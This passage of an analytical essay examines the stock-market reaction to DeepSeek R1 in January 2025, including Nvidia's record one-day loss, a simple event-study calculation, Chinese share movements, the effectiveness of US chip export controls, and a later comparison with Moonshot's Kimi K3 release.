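| Fri 24 Jan | $142.62 (−3.1%) | 6,101.24 (−0.3%) | Outside analyses of R1 are circulating |
| Mon 27 Jan | $118.42 (−17.0%) | 6,012.28 (−1.5%) | DeepSeek's app is top of the US App Store |
| Tue 28 Jan | $128.99 (+8.9%) | 6,067.70 (+0.9%) | Wall Street analysts call the sell-off overdone |

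Monday's fall took about $589 billion off Nvidia's market value, the largest one-day loss in stock market history, according to *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On Tuesday the shares recovered a little over two-fifths of the drop. *Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff* (Confino, 2025) reported that day that Wall Street expected the industry to bounce back. The rebound didn't last, and on 3 February Nvidia closed at $116.66, lower than on the day of the crash.

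The rise earlier in the week owed a good deal to Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle to invest $500 billion in AI infrastructure, which Trump announced on 21 January. Briefing.com's *Weekly Wrap* credited both the plan and relief that Trump had not immediately imposed a heavy tariff on China. A promise to buy computing on that scale is very good news for Nvidia, so the announcement could have hidden some early worry about R1.

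Some of Friday's 3.1% fall may have been the start of the DeepSeek sell-off. But Texas Instruments had just given a disappointing forecast and lost 7.5%, and chip shares as a group fell 1.9%, according to Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* for that day.

### Why investors sold

Investors worried that AI companies would need fewer chips than expected. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's best reasoning model at a small fraction of the price, and DeepSeek had reported a training cost of $5.576 million for V3, the model underneath it. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compares this figure with Stanford's estimates of computing costs for earlier American models: about $79 million for GPT-4, $170 million for the largest Llama 3.1 and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

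DeepSeek's figure covers less than many readers assumed. It is only a notional rent for chips, equivalent to hiring 2,048 of them for about eight weeks, and it excludes wages, data, earlier research and trial runs. It is also not the cost of R1, although *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* uses it that way. R1's reinforcement learning cost about $294,000 more, according to a later estimate that Taboga cites.

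The cost figure was also a month old. UBS's *Tech stocks slide on DeepSeek concerns* pointed out that DeepSeek had launched V3 on 26 December. Nvidia closed higher on 24 January than it had on the day of that launch. The change in late January came partly from R1 itself and partly from wider attention. In China, according to Yicai Global's *Blowing up on the weekend, DeepSeek swiped the screen overnight* (2025), technology and investment circles were suddenly talking about DeepSeek again on the weekend of 25 and 26 January. By Monday its app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US chart. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026), a study of how interest in AI spread on that social network, treats 27 January as the peak of mainstream attention for this reason. The app's ranking was not evidence of what the model cost to train, but it made the cost claims much harder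 to ignore.

The pattern of losses fits this explanation. Taboga finds that an index of semiconductor shares fell 9.1%, while Meta rose 1.9% and Amazon 0.2%. Utilities that hoped to supply data centres fell sharply, according to the Associated Press, but the Dow Jones index gained 0.7%, and Milwaukee Independent reported that most US shares rose. If investors had been reacting to a Chinese rival with the state behind it, the American companies that build competing models should have lost the most. Alphabet lost 4.2%, but Meta rose, even though it gave its models away and so had an obvious rival in DeepSeek.

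The Reuters profile of Liang, posted by Fidelity as *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, also covers the symposium but attributes the sell-off to DeepSeek's cheap assistant.

### An event study of two days

An event study measures how far a share moved beyond what the general market's move would explain. The difference is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = share's return − (alpha + beta × market return)

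Beta is how strongly the share normally moves with the market, and alpha is its usual return when the market is flat. Researchers estimate both from earlier prices. A rough calculation can assume that alpha is zero and beta is 2, so that Nvidia normally moves 2% when the S&P 500 moves 1%.

- 21 January: 2.27% − (2 × 0.9%) = about +0.5%
- 27 January: −16.97% − (2 × −1.46%) = about −14.1%

The choice of beta matters little. With a beta of 1.5, Nvidia's abnormal returns are +0.9% on 21 January and −14.8% on 27 January, and with 2.5 they are zero and −13.3%. The approximate index figure for 21 January also matters little. The S&P 500 rose on both the 21st and the 22nd, by about 1.5% in all, so with a beta of 2 Nvidia's abnormal return on the 21st can't have been worse than about −0.7%. The result for 27 January, if anything, understates Nvidia's abnormal loss, because Nvidia is a large part of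 the index and its fall lowered the index too.

A move of half a percent is small for Nvidia. The share moved by about 3% or more on six of the ten trading days from 3 to 17 January, so an effect of a percent or two would not stand out from its usual movements. From 17 to 24 January its abnormal return was about +0.1%, again assuming a beta of 2. The calculation therefore rules out a large visible reaction in the first week, but not a small one or one that Stargate offset.

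An event study of Nvidia's share price can't separate the effect of the meeting from that of R1, because American prices first reflected both on 21 January. If Nvidia had dropped 10% that morning, the formula would have given a large negative number, with no way to divide it between the two. More data on Nvidia or a better estimate of beta would not help, because both events would still fall on the same trading day.

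Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026, half a year away from the premier's January consultations, gives some idea of how a Chinese model can affect share prices without a symposium on the same day. Taboga finds that the S&P 500 fell 1.5% over the days around the release, the same as on 27 January 2025, and the Nasdaq 100 fell 3.1%, compared with 3.0% in 2025. Nvidia fell less than in 2025, by 4.6%, and the heaviest losses were at other Chinese model companies, with Zhipu down 35.1% and MiniMax 17.1%. Taboga's explanation is that K3 was priced like a leading model, so its release gave investors no new information about the cost of computing. The comparison is loose because chip shares were already being revalued that July and the conflict between the United States and Iran had flared up again. Taboga does not claim that either release caused the falls.

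Published studies of the DeepSeek shock mostly leave politics aside. Yue Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, found that US companies with high exposure to generative AI gained 1.2% relative to those with low exposure, after adjusting for the market. The gain was larger among companies short of finance, which fits the idea that a free model helps companies that want to use AI while hurting those that sell the chips. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) lists two dates for R1, its release and the US market's recognition of it a week later, and uses the release date in its event studies. A study that covers only a day or two either side of 20 January will miss the crash.

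### Chinese shares on 21 and 22 January

The mainland Chinese market is a better place to look for an effect of the meeting. On the evening of 20 January, state television showed Liang with the premier, so Chinese investors, who are used to reading such political signals, could trade on the news the next morning.

There is little sign that Chinese investors reacted to the symposium. On 21 January the Shanghai index slipped 0.05%, and humanoid robot and smart glasses shares led the gains, according to Xinhua's *Chinese shares close mixed Tuesday* (2025). On 22 January more than 4,200 shares fell after Trump talked of a 10% tariff on Chinese goods. Makers of AI hardware such as optical modules, copper cable and liquid cooling rose steeply that day, but Gelonghui's market report *A股收評* and the Hong Kong financial site Finet (財華香港網) both linked the cable makers' gains to Stargate. Neither mentioned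 DeepSeek or the symposium.

DeepSeek and High-Flyer were private, so anyone who wanted to bet on them had to find a listed company with some connection. The favourite was Merit Interactive, a data company on the Shenzhen exchange, though its connection was thin. A major shareholder in a High-Flyer company had once been a core member of Merit's founding team, but Merit explained in a filing on 5 February that it owned no part of High-Flyer or DeepSeek and had supplied DeepSeek with no data. It also reported an abnormal rise in its shares over 23, 24 and 27 January, when they beat the exchange's benchmark by more than 30 percentage points in total. In a second filing a day later, Merit put the excess at over 100 points for the seven trading days from 21 January to 6 February.

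These are running totals, so they don't rule out a smaller move on 21 or 22 January. Such a move would be hard to interpret, because on the 21st Merit also published a profit forecast and announced that it was suing Apple for 103 million yuan over a patent. The steep part of the rise came later, as interest in R1 grew.

Li (2025), in *Impact of the DeepSeek-R1 Model Launch on the Value of Chinese AI*, studied 152 mainland companies with AI businesses. Li estimated each share's normal relation to the CSI 300, an index of large mainland companies, over 120 earlier trading days, then added up the abnormal returns around 20 January. The average total was −1.5% from two trading days before 20 January through 22 January, and +5.9% from 20 January through the tenth trading day after it.

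The 38 companies that supplied computing power did better, gaining 3.0% in the short window and 15.1% in the longer one. But the short window includes the day of the Stargate rally, which lifted this kind of company, and the longer one runs past the Lunar New Year holiday to 11 February, by which time DeepSeek was famous. Li's results are also less certain than they look. The tests count each company on each day as a separate observation, which exaggerates their statistical significance. When Li replaced the CSI 300 with an index of smaller companies, the ten-day gain for the whole sample shrank from 5.9% to 1.1%.

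The average price fell slightly in those first two days, which suggests that investors did not take the premier's invitation as a strong signal to buy Chinese AI. By 27 January, when DeepSeek did move Chinese shares, some of the effects were the same as in New York. In Hong Kong, the chipmaker SMIC closed more than 7% down while companies associated with DeepSeek surged, Gelonghui reported. Investors there also marked down a chipmaker because of a cheap model, even though the chipmaker was Chinese.

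### Whether export controls had failed

The crash turned a technical question about DeepSeek's model into a political one about what purpose US export controls served if a Chinese company could build such a model under them.

*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* counts R1 as evidence that the American export controls on chips had failed. It says DeepSeek's engineering showed that better algorithms could stand in for raw computing power, and cut the cost of a training run from a presumed $100 million or more to a few million. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) suggests that American restrictions may have encouraged Chinese innovation. It attributes this to the CHIPS Act, which is mainly a law to subsidise chipmaking in the United States, but the argument applies equally to the export controls, because engineers who can't buy more chips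 have reason to get more out of the ones they have.

There was some evidence that the chip controls were having an effect. Liang had reportedly told the premier that chips were a bottleneck, and Geopolitechs also thought DeepSeek was short of them. American laboratories could also copy DeepSeek's published methods and run them on many more chips, so greater efficiency alone would not close the gap. Yet Geopolitechs did not think restricting hardware would stop Chinese progress, because some teams had already secured chips and solved the engineering problems of working with slower ones.

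R1 was a poor test of either view. DeepSeek trained it on H800 chips, which the 2022 export rules allowed, so its success showed a gap in those rules but very little about the tighter 2023 rules. The 2023 rules could only begin to constrain Chinese companies once they had to replace or add to their existing chips.

The investors who sold Nvidia on 27 January were right that AI was getting cheaper, but wrong that greater efficiency would reduce demand for chips. Taboga reports that Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the period ending April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many models, grew from 0.53 trillion tokens at R1's release to 58 trillion in July 2026. People used much more AI once it was cheap, and reasoning models need more computing for each task.

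The controls have not kept Chinese laboratories away from the frontier. Kimi K3 has about four times as many parameters as R1 and ranked third on a broad index of model ability at its release, behind one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. But within days Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions because it could not meet demand. A sudden rush of customers can overwhelm any company, so the pause is suggestive at best. Together with DeepSeek's return to Nvidia after its trouble with Huawei's chips, it seems to support the more modest claim that the controls limit how much computing Chinese companies can get, and so how widely they can offer their models, more than how good their best models are.

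Even that conclusion assumes that Chinese laboratories reached the frontier by their own training. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract some 16 million exchanges from its Claude models, which could serve as training material. The accusation is contested, but if it is true, some of the progress that people cite against the chip controls came from training on Claude's outputs, which the controls do not cover.
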